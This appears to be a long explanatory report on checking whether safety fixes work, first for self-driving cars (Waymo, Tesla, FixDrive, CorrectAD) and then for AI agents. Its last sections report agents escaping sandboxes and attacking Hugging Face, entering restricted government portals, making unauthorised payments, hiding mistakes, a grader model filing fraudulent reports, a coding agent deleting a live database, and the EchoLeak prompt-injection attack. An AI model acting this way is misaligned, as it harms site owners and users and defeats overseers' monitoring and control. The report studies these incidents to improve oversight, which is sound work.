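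NHTSA closes cases based on its priorities. When it ended its inquiry into Smart Summon, a feature that moves a Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat, it said that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", Electrek reported.

Seasons can produce a false improvement or hide a real one. Seven million miles without a school-bus citation would not show that a fix worked if Waymo's cars drove them in July, when most schools are closed. Tesla released its update in December, so the first results came from winter roads, where cars presumably lose grip more often. Comparing the same months in different years helps, provided little else has changed.

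Expanding into new cities changes a fleet's mix of driving. Imagine a fleet that has 10 incidents in 10 million miles in a busy city. The next year it drives the same distance there, again with 10 incidents, and adds 10 million miles in quiet suburbs, with two. Its overall rate falls from 1 to 0.6 incidents per million miles, a 40% improvement, although neither place became safer. The company should compare each city's incident rate with that city's own rate in earlier years.

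Other changes in the same release also make it hard to isolate the effect of one fix. If Autopilot's loss-of-grip crashes fell during 2024, the hydroplaning update would be a more likely cause than a larger warning on the screen. Smart Summon received six updates before NHTSA closed that case. Unless a company releases changes separately or switches each one on for different cars, road data will show at best whether the whole package helped.

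### Getting an answer sooner

Counting near misses gives faster results. If an event is 100 times as common as a fatal crash, the test needs 6 million miles instead of 600 million. As with minor accidents at a refinery, this works only if the chance that a near miss becomes a crash stays the same. A change that suppresses hard braking, for example, would reduce recorded near misses but make the remaining ones more dangerous.

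In Tesla's recall, NHTSA asked for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings before and after the update. But the update changed when Autopilot issues a warning, so the count could rise even if drivers were no less attentive. It would be better to measure how long drivers look away from the road, using the same definition before and after the update. That data could come only from cars with a cabin camera whose owners share it.

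A staged rollout is the best way to avoid most of the distortions. If the company updates a randomly chosen half of its cars first, both halves drive in the same weather and the same cities, under the same reporting rules. Chance can still create a difference between them, so the comparison needs enough events. At the old citation rate, Waymo would have needed about 84 million miles, or 42 weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting that a fix had halved the rate. For a fix that removed 90% of violations, it would have needed about 17 million miles.

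No company should leave half its cars passing school buses for 42 weeks to get a better estimate. A staged rollout makes sense when the benefit of a change is uncertain, or when the first stage is short and used to check for new problems. When the danger is known, the company could restrict the cars still waiting for the update.

Tesla's rollout gave NHTSA a rough natural version of such a trial, since cars with and without the update were on the road at the same time. But owners who delay an update may differ from those who install it at once, and the group without the update soon shrank. Tesla had updated 94% of the recalled cars by July 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

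Simulation needs no road miles, but its results depend on whether the simulated sensors, road users and drivers behave like real ones. Newsday reported that NHTSA is examining nine crashes of cars using FSD in sun glare, dust or fog, and that Tesla has told the agency newer software would have prevented three of them. Even if Tesla is right, nine crashes are a small sample, and the update could prevent anywhere from about 7% to 70% of such crashes. Replaying past crashes also can't reveal crashes that the new software would cause, because those aren't in the sample.

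It makes sense to use simulation to reject bad fixes before release, then near-miss data to look for an early effect, and much later crash data to check whether the early signs were right.

### Waymo's crash rate and what it leaves out

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers. Its latest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five areas up to June 2026. The company calculates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury. On its safety page, it also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes.

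Those last two numbers imply about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. An average estimated from 3 crashes is very uncertain, but even if the true average were near 9, the top of the 95% range, the reduction would still be about 85%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though an unsuitable benchmark could explain some of it.

Other comparisons also found fewer crashes, with smaller reductions for less serious ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). That average hides a higher crash rate than human drivers' in Austin, though the Austin result probably rests on few miles because Waymo did not open its service widely there until 2025.

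Insurance claims address a different objection, that Waymo's new cars have an unfair advantage over the older ones many people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and still 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Quartz (2026) notes another limit, that Waymo's record comes entirely from urban roads it had already mapped.

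In June 2025, Waymo changed its public data site to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025), so anyone tracking a trend needs to check that the older and newer figures count the same things.

None of this shows whether a particular defect is gone. Suppose a software fault caused one serious-injury crash every 100 million miles. It would add almost 3 crashes to Waymo's total and nearly double its rate, but the company could still report 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers without having fixed the fault.

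Breaking the total down by type of crash helps a little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues, who divided Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This shows where the cars are strongest, but a group such as "intersection crashes" still contains many different faults, and a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash doesn't appear in any group.

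Waymo's school-bus violations led to no reported collisions, so they did not affect its injury rate before or after the fix. Blocking an ambulance doesn't affect that rate either. A Waymo car blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). The company's published crash rate would be the same whether or not it fixed that behaviour.

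## Automated repair of driving software from incident logs

Waymo spent weeks on software to keep its cars out of freeway work zones, but some of the cars drove into closed lanes again that autumn. Several research groups are trying to automate such repairs with programs that take the log of a failure and produce a fix. They have tested their systems almost entirely in simulators and on recorded drives.

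*FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, which works with Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. FixDrive takes the log of a simulated drive and the rule the car broke, and produces a short program that changes how Apollo drives in certain circumstances.

### From a log to two moments

About a hundred times a second, a log records what the car detected, what it expected other road users to do, the path it planned and the commands it sent. Giving all of that to a language model would be slow and expensive, so FixDrive first reduces the log to a trace. The trace lists only the quantities relevant to the rule at each time step, such as the car's speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

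The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to check. FixDrive uses signal temporal logic, a notation that adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary comparisons. A speed limit of 60 km/h becomes

$$\Box(v < 60)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and the square means "always". The notation can also express less obvious requirements. To finish its journey, for example, the car must at every moment either get moving within a set time or be within 5 metres of its destination.

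A simple true-or-false check would show when the car broke the speed limit, but not when it started to get close. FixDrive therefore calculates a margin, known as robustness. For the speed limit, the margin after $k$ steps is

$$\rho_k = \min_{0 \le t \le k} (60 - v_t)$$

which is the smallest gap so far between the car's speed and the limit. The car has obeyed the rule as long as the margin is above zero. If a rule has two parts joined by "and", its margin is the smaller of the two. If "or" joins them, it is the larger.

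Suppose a car's speed rises by 1 km/h at every step, from 0 to 90 km/h. The margin is 5 at step 55, zero at step 60 and −30 at the end. FixDrive identifies two moments in this trace. The violation moment is the first step at which the margin is zero or less, which is step 60. The near-miss moment is the first step at which the margin falls to a threshold that the user chooses. If the threshold is 5, that is step 55. The near-miss moment is a point within the incident, not a separate event that ended harmlessly, and is meant to show the situation while the car could still have done something else.

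The margin's units depend on the rule. A threshold of 15 means 15 km/h below a speed limit but about 15 metres from another vehicle, so the same threshold can give a long warning for one rule and a very short one for another.

### From two pictures to a rule

FixDrive captures Apollo's display at both moments. Each picture shows the road from above, with coloured boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that Apollo detected, and lines for their predicted paths. The car's speed, steering angle and the state of the traffic light appear next to it.

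GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, receives both pictures and a prompt to suppose that it is a driver. The prompt also includes the weather, the meaning of the colours, the broken rule, the time between the pictures and some of Apollo's default settings.

The model's output must be written in μDrive, a small language for driving rules. A rule has a name, a trigger that activates it and at least one action. It can also have conditions and an event that ends it. FixDrive constrains the output to this structure, so the program is always valid, though it may not be a good one.

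In one test, Apollo turned right on a green light and hit a vehicle going straight. FixDrive produced a program that prevented the crash.

| Line of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trigger: `always` | The rule can apply anywhere, not only at junctions. |
| Condition: `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)` | It takes effect only when a vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. |
| Action: `follow_dist(10)` | The car keeps 10 metres behind a vehicle it is following. |
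| Action: `yield_dist(15)` | It leaves 15 metres when giving way. |
| Action: `overtake_dist(20)` | It leaves 20 metres when overtaking. |
| Action: `obstacle_stop_dist(10)` | It stops 10 metres short of an obstacle. |
| Action: `obstacle_decrease_ratio(1)` | This sets how strongly the car responds to obstacles. |

The rule adjusts existing settings in Apollo's planning software without changing its code. An engineer can read it in a minute and see that it doesn't cover turning or right of way. A fast vehicle might also trigger the rule too late for the larger distances to help, since at 50 km/h it covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds.

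The same program contains another rule, which makes the car stop 5 metres short at a red light. The rule is probably harmless, but the crash happened on green, so it has nothing to do with the failure, and a replay in which the light stays green can't test it.

### How often the repairs worked

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight scenarios in which Apollo regularly broke a rule. They generated 20 programs for each scenario and replayed the scenario with every program. They also compared FixDrive with an older system by some of the same researchers. *REDriver* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of margin during the drive and adjusted the planned path whenever the car was likely to break a rule.

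| What Apollo did wrong | Runs without a violation, Apollo alone | Runs without a violation, with REDriver | FixDrive programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned right into the path of a vehicle going straight on | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turned left at a stop sign into oncoming traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
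| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Drove faster than 30 km/h in bad weather | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandled a junction blocked by traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

For every scenario, the best FixDrive program prevented the violation in all repeated runs. FixDrive did best where changing one setting was enough, such as lowering the speed in fog. It did worst where the car had to go around something, partly because Apollo's cautious design can prevent overtaking even when the program is meant to encourage it.

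These low success rates matter less because attempts are quick and cheap. FixDrive took between 3.5 and 12 minutes to turn a log into a program, and spent most of that time building and searching the trace. Each query to GPT-4 Turbo cost about 8 cents, so 20 attempts cost about $1.60. An engineer can discard most of the programs if the simulator reliably identifies the bad ones.

That depends on how well the rule describes safe driving. The collision rule only requires the car to stay more than 0.1 metres from everything else. In the right-turn scenario, the repaired car exceeded that by an average of 1.37 metres, so on average it came within about 1.5 metres of something. That distance might be fine at walking pace but alarming at 40 km/h, and the rule is the same at both speeds.

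On average, 51% of the programs worked when GPT-4 Turbo received pictures, compared with 18% when it received written descriptions of the same two moments. Text did as well as pictures in only one scenario, speeding in bad weather.

The results also depended on the threshold. Sun and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 30, with up to ten attempts per scenario. FixDrive solved four scenarios at every threshold, but it solved the right-turn crash only at 15. At lower thresholds the first picture showed the car already in the other vehicle's way, and at 20 it showed the car before it had begun to turn. FixDrive freed the car stuck behind a stationary vehicle only at 10 and 15. Luck may account for some of this, because ten attempts at a scenario with a 15% success rate will all fail about one time in five.

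Only a threshold of 15 worked for all eight scenarios, so the researchers used it for their main results. In effect, they tuned FixDrive on the same failures they used to test it. An engineer with a new failure wouldn't know the right threshold in advance, but could easily try several.

### Whether the rules help elsewhere

To see how the repairs affected ordinary driving, Sun and colleagues loaded all 22 programs from the eight scenarios into Apollo together and ran it through 269 other scenarios that come with the software, including lane changes, U-turns and yielding to pedestrians. Completed trips rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight.

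The improvement in completed trips is probably real. The modified software completed every trip that the original had, plus nine more, plausibly because the new rules left more room behind stationary vehicles. Apollo had sometimes stopped too close to get round them. The fall in accidents is too small to be evidence of an improvement. In the eight that remained, other road users ran into the car, usually from behind after it had stopped.

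These 269 scenarios are mainly a regression test. About 260 had no accident before the repairs, and none of those had one afterwards. By the rule of three, the new rules could still cause an accident in up to about one in 90 such scenarios. Because the researchers loaded all the programs at once, the results don't show which ones helped or whether some partly cancelled each other out.

Replaying the right-turn crash 20 times shows that the repair works consistently in that crash, but none of these results show that FixDrive removed the eight original hazards. To find out whether Apollo had become better at giving way, the researchers would have had to vary the other vehicle's speed, direction and size, or partly hide it behind a lorry. Without such tests, a program can pass only because it suits one scene, which also happens in automatic repair of ordinary software.

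*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can generate these variations. A language model turns traffic laws into descriptions of driving scenes, and a search algorithm varies the details to find borderline cases in which Apollo is likely to misbehave. The researchers applied the method to ten real traffic regulations. Engineers could test FixDrive much better by generating new scenes for the law that the car had broken and using them only after choosing a repair.

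The eight failures may also be unusually suitable for FixDrive, because they came from the project that developed μDrive. The μDrive language can change only the settings that the planning software makes available and use only the conditions that the car detects. Apollo's planner has many such settings, but a company whose planner is one large neural network may have few.

FixDrive would also struggle with perception failures. Its pictures come from Apollo's own display, so they would omit anything Apollo failed to detect. In the invented case of the driveway chain, which a filter discarded as noise, both pictures would have shown a clear driveway, and a rule about nearby obstacles would never have taken effect. A newer model than GPT-4 Turbo would probably write better rules, but it would have the same pictures to work from.

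### New training data from old failures

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path for the car. Engineers can't fix it by adjusting a setting such as following distance, so they usually change its training data. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

In a car company, a product manager typically reviews failures and asks a data team to collect and label similar scenes. Ma and colleagues say this often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. CorrectAD replaces most of that work with the following steps:

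1. It finds scenes in which the planned path for the next few seconds would hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or a barrier.
2. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, receives images from six cameras with the planned path drawn on them. It decides whether the cause lies in the foreground, the background or the weather, and then describes it in more detail.
3. A language model turns the description into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings. CorrectAD finds existing training scenes that match and extracts their layouts.
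4. A video generator called DriveSora produces new footage from those layouts. The layout already specifies where each vehicle is, so nobody has to label the footage.
5. The planner trains on the old and new footage together, and the process starts again.

After three rounds, the collision rate of the planner UniAD fell from 0.31% to 0.19% on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The analysis of causes seems to have been important, because the rate stayed at 0.31% when Ma and colleagues generated new footage without it. The gain was smaller for another planner, VAD, whose rate fell from 0.22% to 0.20%.

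CorrectAD collects its failures from the training scenes and measures its results on different scenes, which gives better evidence of generalisation than FixDrive's replays. But retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, and the counts of individual failures show that it did.

| Round | Failures fixed | New failures | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
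| 2 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 14 |

Over the three rounds, CorrectAD fixed 16 failures and introduced eight. New failures became more common relative to fixes, so further rounds might have brought little improvement. The paper's headline claim that CorrectAD corrects 62.5% of failures does not match these counts. Of the 16 failures present before the last round, 10 (62.5%) remained after it, so the figure appears to be the share that CorrectAD did not correct.

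Diagnosis is the weakest step. The three categories come from experts' explanations of only 27 failures, and a category such as "weather" is too broad to define a hazard. In one example from the paper, the experts and GPT-4o both blamed a slippery road for a collision in the rain. However, the "collision" was only a planned path that overlapped with something in a recording, so the road's grip could not have caused it. Extra footage of rain may still help the planner recognise objects in poor visibility, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

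Testing on recordings has other limits. The surrounding traffic can't react to the car, and the car never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Nearly three quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. CorrectAD counts only collisions as failures, so a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not have counted as one. Waymo also trains its software on improved versions of scenes that its cars handled badly, but it can search millions of miles of its own driving for them.

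### Correcting the car while it drives

Engineers can add a separate program that overrides the driving software when danger is near, instead of repairing the software itself. REDriver, an early example, worked well against speeding in bad weather but prevented neither of the two collisions in the FixDrive tests. In the right-turn crash, Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would not be in its way. REDriver relied on the same prediction, so it could not reverse Apollo's decision not to yield.

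In *ADReFT*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on failed tests to estimate how dangerous a situation is from nearby vehicles and the car's planned path. If the danger is high enough, the network can replace the car's throttle or brake command with a more cautious one.

The researchers first taught the network to brake as hard as possible at dangerous moments, which they defined as those when the car was within 1 metre of something or less than three seconds from a collision. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to find gentler responses that still avoided a crash.

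ADReFT was tested in simulation with two driving systems, Roach and Pylot, in situations such as turning at junctions and merging. It prevented 90.5% of Roach's collisions and 78.5% of Pylot's. It also caused new failures in 5.5% of Roach's previously successful runs and 2.5% of Pylot's.

The researchers also report overall improvements of 85% and 76%, calculated as the percentage of collisions prevented minus the percentage of good runs spoiled. This subtraction makes sense only if collisions and good runs are equally common, as they were in the test. On real roads, almost every trip is a good run. At these rates, ADReFT would prevent more failures than it caused only if at least 6% of Roach's trips, or 3% of Pylot's, would otherwise have ended in a collision. ADReFT would presumably interfere less on a quiet road than in the risky situations tested, but the published results don't show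 how much less, which a company would need to know before installing it.

About half of the moments that ADReFT flagged as dangerous were false alarms by the researchers' own labels. ADReFT also can't steer, and the tests gave it perfect information about its surroundings. But when Cheng and colleagues used three automated testing tools to search for new collisions in the same five types of situation, the tools found far fewer with ADReFT running. This is stronger evidence than replaying old crashes, because the tools could search for weaknesses in the corrected system.

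The driving software may also respond badly to being overridden. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, added a simple recovery program to a trained driving network that often got stuck. The program reversed the car out of trouble, but overall performance got worse in all three test scenarios. The network had never learned to drive with such interruptions. Performance improved when they trained the network alongside the recovery program, with rewards based on cause-and-effect relationships from driving logs.

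A more recent system, *AutoAgent0* (2026), can override the planner and search for a better manoeuvre. A separate checker compares each planned path with its own picture of the scene. If it rejects every path, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle. The checker examines that choice too, and the model can use the reasons for a rejection to try again. With the SparseDriveV2 planner, this raised the share of simulated routes completed successfully from 63.4% to 83.4%.

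Tests of the separate parts show a trade-off between avoiding collisions and making progress. The checker alone reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but it also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often had no alternative to stopping. A better picture of the scene raised the success rate to 74.0% and cut collisions to 0.050 per route. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions rose again to 0.145 per route. Six other override methods all reduced the success rate of the same planner.

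The vision-language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. That is acceptable for a car stopped behind a parked lorry but not for one about to hit a pedestrian, so a simpler program still has to handle fast braking.

An override can work even if nobody knows why the driving software fails, which makes it useful soon after an incident. But the fault remains, and the car depends on the override every time the fault recurs. If the company records only collisions, its engineers won't see the fault when the override prevents one. They should log each intervention as a near miss and investigate it.

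### Finding the fault

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens after a test or a drive has revealed a failure. It identifies only 15 relevant papers published from 2015 to early 2025. The study excludes general research on repairing neural networks, and FixDrive is not among the 15 papers.

Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into four tasks: simplifying the scenario, locating the fault, explaining the failure and repairing it. Only three of the papers cover repair, and only five deal mainly with failures after deployment. Most of the others are for developers who are still building the system and know it well.

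The biggest gap is that no existing tool can automatically find the lines of code responsible for a driving failure. In ordinary software, engineers can narrow down a fault by comparing the code that runs in failed tests with the code that runs in successful ones. This doesn't help much with a self-driving car, because most of its software runs on every trip. The repair may also be spread over many places. One study of real bugs in driving software found that fixing an implementation error changed 104 lines of code on average.

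Different faults can also produce the same crash. A car that hits the vehicle in front may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but never sent the command to brake. Current tools are usually designed to find the single most likely cause, but a crash can have several, as the Tempe crash did.

Simplifying a crash scenario is hard. Engineers can remove other vehicles from a simulation one at a time to see which ones were necessary for the crash. But a vehicle that never came near the self-driving car may have delayed another one that did, so removing it can prevent the crash without revealing a cause. Simulators can also give different results when they run the same scenario twice.

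FixDrive, CorrectAD and the override systems can all prevent a failure without locating the fault in the software. This saves time, but engineers may miss other consequences of the same fault. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus violations to a feature that moved the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. If μDrive had a condition for an extended stop arm, FixDrive could perhaps have written a rule that made the cars wait. But engineers who relied on that rule would have had no reason to check whether the feature also made cars move off when they should have waited for something else.

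## Incidents with AI agents built on language models

An engineer investigating a self-driving car can often identify which component made the mistake, even without finding the faulty code. This is harder with an AI agent because most of its decisions come from a single language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. An agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the result until the task is finished. Coding agents edit files and run commands, while others browse websites, send email or make payments. The code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions it chooses.

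### What an agent's record holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The activity log should contain the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, everything the agent read, each tool call with its result, and the agent's outputs. Investigators also need to know the exact version of the model, its settings, its recent changes, and what each tool allowed the agent to do.

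Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and car logs contain nothing similar. This reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat on a test before the agent carries it out. But it doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so it is only a clue to the cause. Developers can also make it less reliable by penalising a model for writing about cheating. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that the model can then learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

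Companies can replay these records, much as engineers replay a drive. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from a public collection, had five newer models write new final answers, and graded those answers for 19 kinds of failure. An agent's work is harder to replay because someone has to rebuild the websites and databases the agent used, and the same model may act differently on each run.

Logs of an incident may also be deleted before an investigator hears about it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage.

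### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They use "cognitive error" to mean a flaw in the agent's observable behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can access a user's email and other company data. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything.

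| Kind of cause | What it covers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding | The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop the confidential data from leaving. |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | An attacker could put text into an inbox that Copilot was able to read. |
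| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Copilot did not distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it did and complied anyway. |

The two possibilities in the last row need different fixes. Labelling outside text more clearly might help if the model could not tell who was giving the instructions, but it would do little if the model could tell and obeyed anyway. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after the researchers reported it, but has not published the logs, the model's reasoning or the details of the patch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the patch stops hidden instructions in general or only emails like the one the researchers sent.

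### OpenAI's 19 cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments that should be closed to the outside. Some agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the research organisation METR found in the agents' messages. Agents with an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a board that one of them had opened, and 700 joined the attack without anyone directing them to.

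OpenAI then set up a public page for such incidents. It listed 19 by 16 October, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the six cases OpenAI published in September came from training or evaluation. An agent in training can still do harm if it can reach real websites.

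One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both questioned in their written reasoning whether the action was acceptable, then went ahead. If that reasoning is accurate, neither had overlooked the problem, so reminding them of the rules might not have helped. In other cases agents tried to hide their mistakes, which weakens the monitoring that OpenAI depends on to find incidents.

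OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from a sandbox, put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects a deeper cause. During training, an automated grader scores the agent's work, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including cheating that the grader fails to detect. His explanation is plausible for the hospital data case, because the grader there did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

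In response to these incidents, OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Blocking the internet, like Waymo keeping its cars off freeways, works whatever the cause of the failure, but many customers need agents that can use the internet. Better grading could make agents less inclined to cheat, but OpenAI's public statement includes no measurement of how much it has helped. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Waymo runs a similar risk by using one program both to find poor driving and to check the repair.

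OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that can work for long periods, after limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. A critic on the blog thezvi welcomed the pause and OpenAI's openness, but argued that such measures can reduce the number of incidents while leaving a model that will still get round its restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task.

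The disclosures can't settle that argument, partly because OpenAI has not reported every case. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI disclosed this only after researchers and Reuters had made it public, and explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Outsiders need to know about similar incidents to judge whether a repair worked, even if leaving them out might be a reasonable way to choose examples.

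### How long it took to tell Australia

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

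OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay.

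A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had needed to report within 15 days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard two weeks earlier. But the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident depended on how closely it was watching its agents. The deadline also wouldn't have shortened the government's own delay.

A government review recommended that Australia consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

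### What the law requires and what is missing

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing laws. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property. California gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's definition mostly requires actual harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

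The Medicare breach would probably not have met either definition, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI found no lasting damage. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

The largest gap in AI incident records is near misses. NASA collects reports of them in aviation, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them from AI companies. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitoring tools reported 38.3% of the incidents.

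It isn't clear how to count incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each agent is counted separately. Waymo's clustered entries into work zones raise the same problem. A regulator that counts every agent will record a sudden surge in incidents whenever a company runs many copies at once, but one that counts only the attack may miss how widespread the fault is.

### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

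Wang and colleagues tried to learn from incidents without access to the companies' logs. Their project, ROGUE-AI, used AI agents to find 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and check each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

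They then classified the 199 incidents that suited their method by setting and root cause. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection (instructions hidden in something the agent reads), as in EchoLeak. Another 72 had caused harm in real use, but only two of those involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. Most often, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, or could do something drastic without anyone checking. Public reports may exaggerate this contrast, since a deleted database is easier to notice than a quiet theft of data. Even so, a company that defended its agents only against published attacks would not prevent most of the known harm.

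In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident offline as a project whose tests wipe the live database, then made a second version whose tests use a temporary one. The versions differ only in this hazard, so comparing them is a form of counterfactual simulation. Current models wiped the live data in about half the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second.

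Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. They report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes later attempts with older models and modified set-ups. In the main runs, at least one current model caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%), and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32.

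Public reports rarely include the model's version, its instructions or what it read just before the harmful step, so a replication also depends on how its builders fill these gaps. When a different model rebuilt 11 replications from the same incident records, only six matched the first version on whether the incident happened again. In the replication of the Medicare breach, the agent had a browser with a saved sign-in, and the models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. But according to OpenAI's email, its agent got in without an account or password. The replication is good evidence that current models will enter places they shouldn't, though it doesn't reproduce how OpenAI's agent got in.

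The tests of defences gave the most useful results for repairs. With checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, harm occurred in 26 of 730 runs across the five models, or about 4%. Wang and colleagues then changed the form of the harmful action to get past the check, and harm rose to 98 of 352 runs, or 28%. Tracking where data came from worked better, with harm in none of 141 runs and in three of 62 after similar changes. These changes were made to only some of the incidents, so the percentages before and after are not exactly comparable. Still, many of the checks seem to have blocked the recorded action but missed other ways of causing the same harm.

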